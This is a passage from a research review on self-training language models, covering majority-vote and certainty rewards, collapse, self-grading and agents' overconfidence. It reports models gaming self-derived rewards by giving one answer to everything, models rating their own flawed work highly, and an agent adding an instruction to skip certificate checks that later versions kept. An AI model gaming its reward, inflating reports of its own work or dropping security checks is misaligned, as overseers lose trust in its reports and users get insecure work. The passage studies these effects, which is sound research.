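3. Each solution with that answer earns a reward of 1, and every other solution earns 0.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable.
5. The updated model votes on the next batch of problems.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to a problem whose answer is 15. Six of them say 12, three say 15 and one says 9. The average reward is 0.6, so each solution that says 12 has an advantage of +0.4. The other four, including the three correct ones, have −0.6. With an answer key, the correct solutions would have an advantage of +0.7 and the rest −0.3.

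A certainty reward needs no vote, because it is calculated from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution, which favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token solution gets a reward of 0.35 and a hundred-token solution gets 0.00003. Another version averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which favours padding. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 average −0.69, but adding 90 tokens with a probability of 0.99 raises the average to −0.08, even if the added tokens only repeat earlier text.

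A model can also grade its own work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model write and score several responses to each request, then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. The updated model then wrote and graded the next set. This method works for essays and advice, which have no final answer to count, but any bias in the model's grading becomes part of the reward.

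### Why agreement pushes an answer towards certainty

Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. The weight of the penalty is called β. He and colleagues show that the best response to a majority reward is to multiply the probability of every rewarded solution by e^(1/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the majority answer starts with probability p, a fully optimised update gives it

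p′ = p × e^(1/β) / [p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p)]

In odds, this is

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Neither formula depends on whether the answer is right. As long as the same answer keeps winning the vote, every update multiplies its odds by the same factor, and its probability approaches 1.

Suppose 60% of a model's solutions give the same wrong answer, 30% are correct and 10% give some other answer. If each update doubles the odds of the majority answer, the probabilities change as follows.

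| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Agreement minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 30.0 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 18.8% | 56.3 |
| 2 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 75.0 |
| 3 | 92.3% | 5.8% | 86.5 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 1.5% | 96.4 |

The average reward equals the probability that the model gives the majority answer. In this example that answer is wrong, so as the reward rises from 0.60 to 0.98 over five updates, the model almost stops giving the correct answer. If the majority answer had been correct, the same updates would have raised accuracy from 60% to 98%.

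The trader's γ also multiplies odds, but these are odds about his own ability, and he applies γ only to signals he knows were right. The majority reward multiplies the odds of an answer because that answer is popular, without anyone checking whether it is right.

Actual training takes a small step towards each optimum, so the change is slower. The proof also assumes that the penalty is based on drift from the latest version of the model. If the penalty is based on drift from the original model instead, the odds can grow by at most a factor of e^(1/β) over all of training. This limit gives little protection when β is small. Shafayat and colleagues used a β of 0.001, which makes the factor e^1000.

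### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems and tested it on other competition problems. With 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, or 919 from past AIME competitions, training with majority voting essentially matched the best results of training with correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy under majority voting at first rose just as fast as it did with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving the model.

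After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a model that answers "0" to everything. The paper instead proposes rewarding solutions whose intermediate steps consistently point to their final answer. With this reward, a 3B Llama model scored 51.2% on MATH problems, compared with 51.8% after training with correct answers.

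Shafayat and colleagues prevented or delayed the collapse by using fixed votes from the original model, by training only on the easiest third of the problems, or by stopping when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Agreement among the model's own answers was good enough to identify the easy problems, but deciding when to stop still required an outside check.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would avoid the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with majority voting and four certainty rewards, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewards that multiplied token probabilities led to very short answers, and rewards averaged over tokens led to repetition, as the arithmetic above suggests. Training on 128 or fewer problems did not cause a collapse, perhaps because the model's answers soon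 agreed on every problem, leaving nothing more to learn.

The model's earlier training also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles. Majority voting helped only a Qwen model that had already trained on a lot of maths. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps. A Llama model that had gained nothing from voting did improve with it after being trained to imitate written reasoning, and improved more if it had trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before that.

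Rahman et al. also tested self-certainty, which rewards a model for concentrating probability on a few tokens. It made performance collapse in every setting, whereas He et al. had found it among the slowest rewards to fail. The two groups used different models and data, so self-certainty may be stable only under particular conditions.

### How wrong votes can still teach

The doubling example treats each problem separately, and training on single problems gives similar results. When He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems alone, using a certainty reward, it became surer of its original answer in 22 cases, whether that answer was right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

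Yet when they trained the model on six problems for which the best-rewarded solutions were mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. A model that only reinforced its existing answers to each problem could not have learned this.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* how training can work despite wrong votes. Training adds up the changes computed from hundreds of problems and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. In the models they examined, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote on one problem therefore matters little unless wrong votes on other problems push the parameters in the same direction.

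In their measurements, the updates from correct votes shared a direction and added up, while those from wrong votes were no more aligned than updates from random rewards and mostly cancelled out. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 of the problems that had both right and wrong solutions, but the combined update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of them.

To test whether the pattern of errors mattered more than their number, the researchers corrupted about 20% of correct rewards in two ways. Random errors left the direction of the update unchanged. When they chose the errors by solution length, the update's similarity to the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. When they corrupted about 31% of correct rewards by length, the update pointed slightly in the wrong direction.

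Rahman and colleagues found similar resilience when they replaced correct answers with more realistic errors, the model's own most common wrong answers. On maths and science, Qwen models still improved when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, while Llama models got worse results once half were wrong.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that a self-improvement loop can be only as good as the signal that replaces human judgement. Wilson and colleagues' results complicate this, because an inaccurate signal can work well if its errors are unrelated, and a fairly accurate one can fail if its errors have a common cause.

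Their training runs lasted only about 20 steps, so they do not rule out a later collapse. They acknowledge that errors in the same direction do not cancel out, and a habit of giving the same answer to every problem is an extreme example. Even before any collapse, training on correct answers worked better than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of a 64-solution vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on majority votes raised it to 77.2%.

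The same experiment offers a rare comparison of confidence and accuracy. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, one with majority votes and the other with correct answers. The share of solutions that agree with the majority is a simple measure of a model's confidence. In the copy trained with majority votes, agreement exceeded accuracy by 9 points at the start and 15 points at the end. In the copy trained with correct answers, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

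This is close to the test that premise 3 requires, because confidence grew more than accuracy only in the loop that rewarded agreement. But the researchers measured this gap on the training problems, where agreement was itself the reward. The loop also gave no extra credit to known successes, so the gap is evidence of overconfidence but not of the trader's bias.

### Grading and revising without an outside check

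A model's grade of its own answer can work as a reward if checking the answer is much easier than finding it. In a study by He and colleagues, small Qwen models solved Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. The models judged whether each of their solutions was correct and trained on those verdicts. About 200 steps into training, the verdicts became less accurate as the models found wrong solutions that their own checks accepted. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the models' true success rate kept rising.

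The version of the model already trained to follow instructions rose from above 60% to above 80%. The version without that training succeeded with one wording of the judging prompt but failed with another. Checking a sum is also far easier than judging a summary or a research plan, so the result may not apply to the tasks where developers most need a judge.

Self-refinement uses the same kind of verdict without changing the model's parameters. The model writes a draft, criticises it, revises it, and keeps the revision if it gives the new version a higher score. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had older models revise translations ten times. Each translation could lose up to 25 points for errors. A graduate student used the same scale to score 50 Yoruba-to-English translations per model at the start and end.

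The student found no measurable improvement, but the scores the models gave their own translations rose. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at first and by 14.6 at the end. For Gemini, the figure rose from 9.6 to 17.6, and for GPT-3.5 from 19.6 to 21.9. One sentence was about mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as healthy rats that had developed diabetes, revised the wording twice without correcting the mistake, and then gave itself a perfect score.

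Some of this inflation may be the optimizer's curse, because keeping only higher-scoring revisions favours those whose scores are too high by chance.

Hu and Tang (2026) found the same effect without self-grading in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions at a time, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a set of tasks with known answers. When that set had 16 tasks, the final score on it exceeded accuracy on 600 other tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

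Suppose four rewrites are exactly as good as the current instructions. With 16 tasks, each measured gain might typically be off by about 8 points. If those errors are independent, the best of the four will appear, on average, about 8 points better than the current instructions. With 256 tasks, both the typical error and the apparent gain fall to about 2 points.

Most rewrites were worse. After the first round, only 4% to 39% improved on the instructions they would have replaced. Hu and Tang recommend testing the original and current instructions on 64 tasks that the loop never uses for selection. This removes the bias on average, although a single estimate of the gain can be off by about 6 points.

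A score can also mislead without noise if it leaves something out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that an agent can end up solving fewer tasks overall even when its loop accepts only updates that raise a time-limited score. For example, an agent might solve 20 tasks, all too slowly to count. If each update gains one fast solution but loses two slow ones, ten updates raise the score from 0 to 10 while the total number of tasks the agent can solve falls from 20 to 10.

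### What false successes in memory do later

An agent that reuses stored attempts, like the agents Asadolahi and colleagues describe, can act on a wrong verdict long after the attempt is over. The earlier example agent completed 50 of 100 tasks but approved 70. If it stores only the approved attempts, 20 of the 70 are failures.

Suppose the agent then faces similar tasks, picks a precedent at random each time, and succeeds only if that precedent was right. Its success rate rises from 50% to 71%. However, it will probably approve the same mistakes again, which would raise its recorded success rate from 70% to 100%. The memory improves the agent's performance, but the record would then overstate its success rate by 29 percentage points instead of 20. If the agent had a new chance of catching each mistake every time it was repeated, the wrong precedents would gradually become rarer.

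There is some evidence that bad lessons persist. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another's instructions. Some benchmark tasks used security certificates not issued by a trusted authority, and the first agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. They still wrote insecure code after more rounds of improvement on a benchmark without the faulty tasks.

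The false success in that experiment came from a flawed benchmark, so the experiment shows how long a bad lesson can last but not how often agents teach themselves one. Pu and colleagues also cite research in which a growing collection of stored skills made later performance worse. Neither result shows whether false successes in memory raise an agent's estimate of its own chances of success.

### Gains that are not real or do not last

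Researchers can overrate a self-trained model even when they test it against correct answers. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds and gave an untrained copy the same tests. One common measure of new ability counts the problems a model never solved in a set number of attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained copy appeared to gain the ability to solve 7 of the 25 AIME problems it had never solved before, but it solved each of the 7 only once, by luck.

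The researchers then combined eleven tests of the untrained model, or 1,408 attempts per problem, and looked for improvements too large to be luck. They focused on 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times. Learning from a stronger model improved results on 8 to 11 of these problems in each run, while three kinds of self-training improved results on at most two. One of the three used the correct answers to filter the attempts, so false verdicts cannot be the only reason self-training added so little.

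Fine-tuning on solutions that agreed with the majority answer changed average accuracy on AIME by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs that differed only in their random seed. The first run alone would have suggested an improvement. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, the fine-tuned model no longer reliably solved 88 that it had usually solved before. Chance alone would produce about eight such losses.

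When Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning on the same training problems, the model ended up repeating itself endlessly in all three runs. Just before the end of one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and average agreement rose from 78% to 86%, so a developer who watched only the vote would have thought the model was improving. But over the same period, the share of test answers that ran past the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

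A correct reward does not guarantee lasting improvement either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs and used an external grader to run them. The success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall. Penalties for drifting from an earlier model did not prevent the fall.

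A collapse alone therefore doesn't show that a model's own verdicts were at fault. The experiment by Shafayat and colleagues is better evidence of this, because training with correct answers kept working on the same problems. In Lin's runs, the reward fell along with the model's ability, so a developer could notice the collapse and return to an earlier version. Another 20 steps from the version saved at step 50 ended at 81%, while 20 steps from the version saved at step 150 ended at zero. With a majority reward, the collapse raises the reward, so a developer wouldn't see the usual drop.

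### Does the agent's own forecast rise too?

An inflated score inside a loop does not necessarily make the agent overrate itself elsewhere. Hu and Tang's scores could mislead a developer, but the models did not use the scores to predict their own success on new tasks. The models in *Pride and Prejudice* overrated their work, but only particular translations they had just revised.

None of the studies that used a model's votes, certainty or grades as a reward had the trained model forecast its success on new tasks. Wilson and colleagues came closest, but they compared agreement with accuracy on training problems. Sumit and colleagues measured confidence on separate questions, but their loop had no reward.

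In the most extreme cases, a model that gives the same answer to every problem, including new ones, would agree with itself almost perfectly and nearly always be wrong. It would be extremely overconfident if its confidence were measured by how often its answers agree. The model might still state a low chance of success if asked.

To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with its own votes and the other with correct answers. They could then ask each copy, in a fresh conversation, to estimate its chance of solving new problems before trying them. The second copy is necessary because Damani and colleagues found that training with correct answers can itself push stated confidence close to 100%.

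## Do agents overestimate their chances, and does experience correct them?

Agents usually expect to succeed more often than they do, and seeing their own failures corrects only part of the error. Tests of how language models assign credit and blame have found that they favour themselves slightly, but less than people do. Nearly all of this research was done on finished models, so it shows that agents are overconfident but not what caused it.

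### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software problems, to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The average task needed 107 lines of changes across four files. Other agents with the same underlying model then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, and some saw the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the attempt. The rest saw the finished patch (the proposed code changes) and either judged whether it was correct or searched it for bugs before giving an estimate. None could run the tests.

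| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Forecasts fell during the work and jumped once the patch was complete. Claude gave the same attempts an average chance of success of 17% near the end of the work and 61% afterwards, so it doesn't seem to have one fixed estimate of its ability. An unfinished attempt may look worse because it includes errors and dead ends that don't appear in the finished patch.

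The falling forecasts were mostly useless as a warning of failure. Average confidence in attempts that would succeed stayed within five points of average confidence in attempts that would fail. Claude's forecasts dropped further on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures. A supervisor who stopped every attempt in which the agent's confidence fell would have stopped attempts that would have succeeded as well as those that would have failed. Only Gemini became better at telling successes from failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

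### Why seeing the patch did not help

AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, falling from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these falls is statistically significant. But there is no sign of the improvement one would expect, given that a finished patch should provide far more information than a task description.

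Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts agents from what makes the task hard. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before work began, one agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact setting name that the code did not contain. Another agent, after seeing a tidy patch, estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Only GPT was less well calibrated after the work than before it, though they also conclude that this is true of agents in general. GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.35 to 0.42, while Gemini's fell from 0.77 to 0.66 and Claude's hardly changed.

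Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered forecasts by roughly 12 to 15 points. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave the fix 25% after finding that a later step would still drop the new field. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on working and faulty patches, so subtracting a constant from every forecast would have done as well. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on faulty patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These two models may have found real faults, but the samples are too small to rule out chance. The bug search also cost more than twice as much per task as an ordinary review.

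Even these improved forecasts were worse than always predicting each model's overall success rate. That would have produced Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the bug-hunting reviewers scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Consulting several models would not have helped much either. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would pass, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

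To test whether the models were overconfident because they favoured their own work, the researchers had GPT and Gemini rate each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%, so both models preferred GPT's. If the two models favoured themselves equally, these ratings would reflect a shared 21-point preference for GPT's patches and only a 2-point preference for their own. Some of the shared preference may be deserved, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. Self-preference cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence, because Gemini was far too confident in its own patches even though it rated GPT's higher.

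### The same question for newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three open models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2 is among the strongest open models at this work, while Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are small enough to run on a personal device. The table shows each model's success rate and how many points higher its average forecast was.

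| | Success, easier tasks | Overestimate | Success, harder tasks | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

Overestimation grew on the harder tasks, as Moore and Healy's account predicts, but only by two or three points, while success rates fell by 10 to 24 points. The models' forecasts dropped enough to reflect most of the added difficulty, so something else made them too high on both sets of tasks.

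Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work, so comparing the two is the closest thing here to a before-and-after measurement. The trained model succeeded 10 to 13 points more often, but its forecasts, judging from the table, were about three points lower on the easier tasks and seven points lower on the harder ones. This is the reverse of the trader's error. Without another copy trained in a different way, though, the comparison cannot show which part of the training lowered the forecasts.

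On individual tasks, a model's forecast can be only loosely connected to its later verdict. Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance of solving a task that it solved once in 32 attempts, which was not a bad guess. But when it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. On another task, it forecast an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts.

### Sensible decisions from inflated forecasts

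Barkan and colleagues had Llama, GPT and Claude models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

They then offered models the one-dollar coding contracts described earlier, in 512 sequences of nine. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective after its failures. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices and earned roughly nothing.

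Sonnet profited because lower forecasts let it use its existing ability to tell which tasks it could solve. That ability did not improve. Suppose a model accepts any contract with at least a 70% forecast chance of success. If it forecasts 90% on tasks it can solve and 75% on the rest, it accepts everything. If failure then lowers all its forecasts by ten points, it accepts only the solvable tasks and makes the maximum profit, although it ranks the tasks in the same order as before. The models were also risk-averse, so a small drop in a forecast could be enough to make them decline.

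It is hard to know how much of this was learning, because the instructions told models that accepting a contract and failing meant they had been overconfident and should be more careful. A model could lower its forecasts just by following that advice, and the instructions included no matching advice about success.

The models may have updated reasonably even though their final forecasts all remained above one half. A model that starts at 80% and gives that belief as much weight as ten past results should drop only to 67% after four successes in eight contracts. A better test would compare how far forecasts rise after a success with how far they fall after a failure. The 512 sequences suit this test because they cover every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

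In a third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, ten models worked on longer software tasks and updated their forecasts of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length were no better than the others. Kaddour and colleagues saw forecasts fall during the work, but their forecasts came from separate agents that read the attempt, while Barkan's agents each rated their own attempt in the same conversation. The ownership effect could explain the difference, but so could the different models, tasks and instructions.

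### Noticing how a task went

An agent can learn from failure only if it notices that it failed. Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and four chatbots to predict how well they would do at answering trivia questions, forecasting sports and award results, and playing a game of identifying sketches, and then to estimate how well they had done. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's account from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that only the people adjusted their estimates after the tasks. Someone who had predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically guess 16 afterwards.

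The chatbots tended, if anything, to become more confident. Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14. The researchers collected the data over two years from models that are now old. The experiment also tests whether a model can detect its own errors, which is harder than responding to a reported result.

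Telling a model how its past attempts turned out does help if the record is good enough. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept a file of each model's past attempts, with the confidence it had stated and the true outcome. When the model finished a new task, a program found the 50 most similar attempts on which it had stated about the same confidence and calculated the share that had succeeded. The model then read those cases and revised its estimate. The final forecast was the average of that share and the model's revised estimate.

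On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, this correction reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.40 to about 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.087 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stayed at 0.077 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The program's part of the correction doesn't require the model to understand its own performance. If the model has succeeded 60% of the time when it claimed 90% confidence, the program treats a new claim of 90% as 60%. With smaller versions of Qwen, the program's figure remained about as useful, but the model's own reading of its record became less useful.

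The record kept most of its value when the grades came from an independent model that agreed with the true results 91% of the time. When the agent graded itself, the record was worse than one with no outcomes, because the agent misgraded exactly the attempts on which it had been confident but wrong. For premise 4, this means experience can correct an inflated forecast, but a record of the agent's own verdicts may keep it inflated.

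Zhang and colleagues caution that as an agent improves, its old attempts come to resemble another model's. They found that using another model's record made forecasts less accurate on most tasks. Training that rewards accurate forecasts, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, would also need fresh results as the agent changes.

### Credit for gains and blame for losses

The trader's error begins with how credit is assigned, so the most direct test is to ask agents who was responsible for a good or bad result. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 800 agents play a game that 764 people had already played. Two players each chose one of nine places to gather food. Places further along offered more food but carried a greater risk of attack. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each player then rated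 their own share of the credit or blame from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

People took 0.081 more credit for gains than blame for losses, and agents took 0.031 more. The agents' gap was small but statistically clear, and it came almost entirely from whichever agent had made the riskier choice, which on average claimed 0.656 of the credit and accepted 0.568 of the blame. Among people, the gap came mainly from the more cautious partner, who took 0.469 of the credit and 0.300 of the blame. That could be partly fair, since the other player had raised the risk of attack. The agents' gap is harder to defend this way because it came from the player who had raised the risk.

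All the agents used one model, Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that gave them different attitudes to risk. They chose the middle of the scale 74% of the time, a result that may not hold for other models. It is also weak evidence about confidence, because the agents divided responsibility for single outcomes and did not rate their own skill.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, studied only how agents assign blame. They wrote 200 accounts of failures that could be blamed on either the agent or outside circumstances, such as a timeout that might come from slow code or a slow server. Six models each explained every failure twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer.

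When the failure involved two agents, models blamed circumstances in the actor's role but blamed the agent in the reviewer's role in 23% to 31% of cases. They made the opposite switch in 3% to 10%. When the failure involved a human user, the figures were 5% to 29% and 1% to 4%. Models therefore tend to blame circumstances more when they take the actor's role. But GPT-5.1 rarely blamed circumstances in either role when a human user was involved, and blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of those 100 cases.

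The models had not done the failed work, and the accounts had no correct answer, so the switches show that the models were inconsistent, but not which judgement was wrong. A follow-up used failures with known causes, but its prompts told the models to act as a defensive executor and a critical observer, which introduces some of the bias. Training a small model by rewarding it for naming the true cause reduced the pattern from 12.4% to 5.4% of cases on financial questions but barely changed it on database queries.

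Biased self-attribution involves taking credit for success as well as deflecting blame for failure, and an agent that deflects blame might decline credit equally. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test of both, in which researchers tell a model that it has succeeded or failed at a task and ask how far its own qualities explain the result. Also asking the model to forecast its performance on the next task would show whether an agent that takes more credit becomes more confident.

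### Do winning agents grow bolder?

Gervais and Odean's trader places larger orders after successes, but language models in gambling experiments have reacted more strongly to losses than to wins. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six older models play a slot machine on which players lose an average of 10% of each bet. When the models could choose their stakes, the share of their money they bet rose by an average of 28% after a win and 58% after a loss.

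Both averages count any decrease as zero, which exaggerates them. The share also rises after a loss when the bet stays the same, because less money is left, but with fixed bets this added only about 10%. The models were chasing their losses, which overconfidence cannot explain well, since a player who had just lost should trust himself less. A slot machine also involves no skill, so it gives a player no evidence about his ability.

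In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) described earlier gains and losses to models and asked for their next bet. People tend to take more risk after an unrealised loss and less after a realised one. The models bet more after larger realised losses than after a small one. After unrealised gains, they bet less than after breaking even but said they would pick a riskier machine, so the two measures of risk-taking moved in opposite directions.

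Simulated markets come closer to the trader's situation. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) filled markets with agents based on 14 models. They found that the agents sold winning shares, held on to losing ones, and expected recent price movements to continue. If the agents also judged their skill by their realised gains, as Gödker and colleagues' participants did, selling winners and keeping losers could make them overconfident. Researchers could test this by having a computer choose the sales and then asking each agent how it expected to rank.

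However, agents may not share the whole human pattern. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), agents kept prices close to the asset's value, and most models forecast prices more accurately than people. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trading in a simulated year of the American stock market only partly matched theories of behavioural finance. None of these results shows that agents become bolder because past wins have raised their opinion of their own skill.

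### An experiment that could identify the cause

The models in these studies went through several stages of training before anyone measured their confidence, and any stage could have raised their forecasts. Comparing GPT with Claude cannot isolate the effect of any one stage, because the two models differ in all of them.

To test a loop, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differ only in how their training handles failed attempts. Training one copy on successes and another on all attempts would be a poor comparison, because imitating failures can ruin an agent's ability, as it did in *daVinci-Agency*. The second copy might then look overconfident because it had become worse at the tasks.

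A cleaner version would train both copies to act using the same successful attempts. Each attempt would end with a line stating whether the tests had passed. The second copy would also be given failed attempts, but would train only on their closing lines. Both copies would practise stating outcomes and get the same number of training steps. Researchers would then ask each copy, in a fresh conversation, to predict its success on new tasks before attempting them.

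Suppose the original model forecasts a 70% chance of success and succeeds 40% of the time. After training, the copy that saw only successes forecasts 85%, the copy that also saw failures forecasts 78%, and both succeed 50% of the time. Overconfidence rose from 30 percentage points to 35 in the first copy and fell to 28 in the second. Hiding the failures therefore added 7 points, but a study without the second copy would show only the 5-point rise.

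An effect of that size would be easy to miss. If each copy attempted a separate set of 100 tasks, chance alone would typically move the difference between their success rates by about 7 points. With 1,600 tasks each, chance would typically move it by less than 2 points.

Such a result would show that hiding failures had made the agent overconfident, but the agent might still weigh each success correctly. To check for the trader's bias, researchers could tell each copy that its success rate on a new kind of task is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. They could then show it a single result and ask for its chance of being right next time. The correct answer is about 76% after a success and 57% after a failure. A copy that doubled the weight of its successes, like the trader with γ = 2, would answer 81% and 57%.
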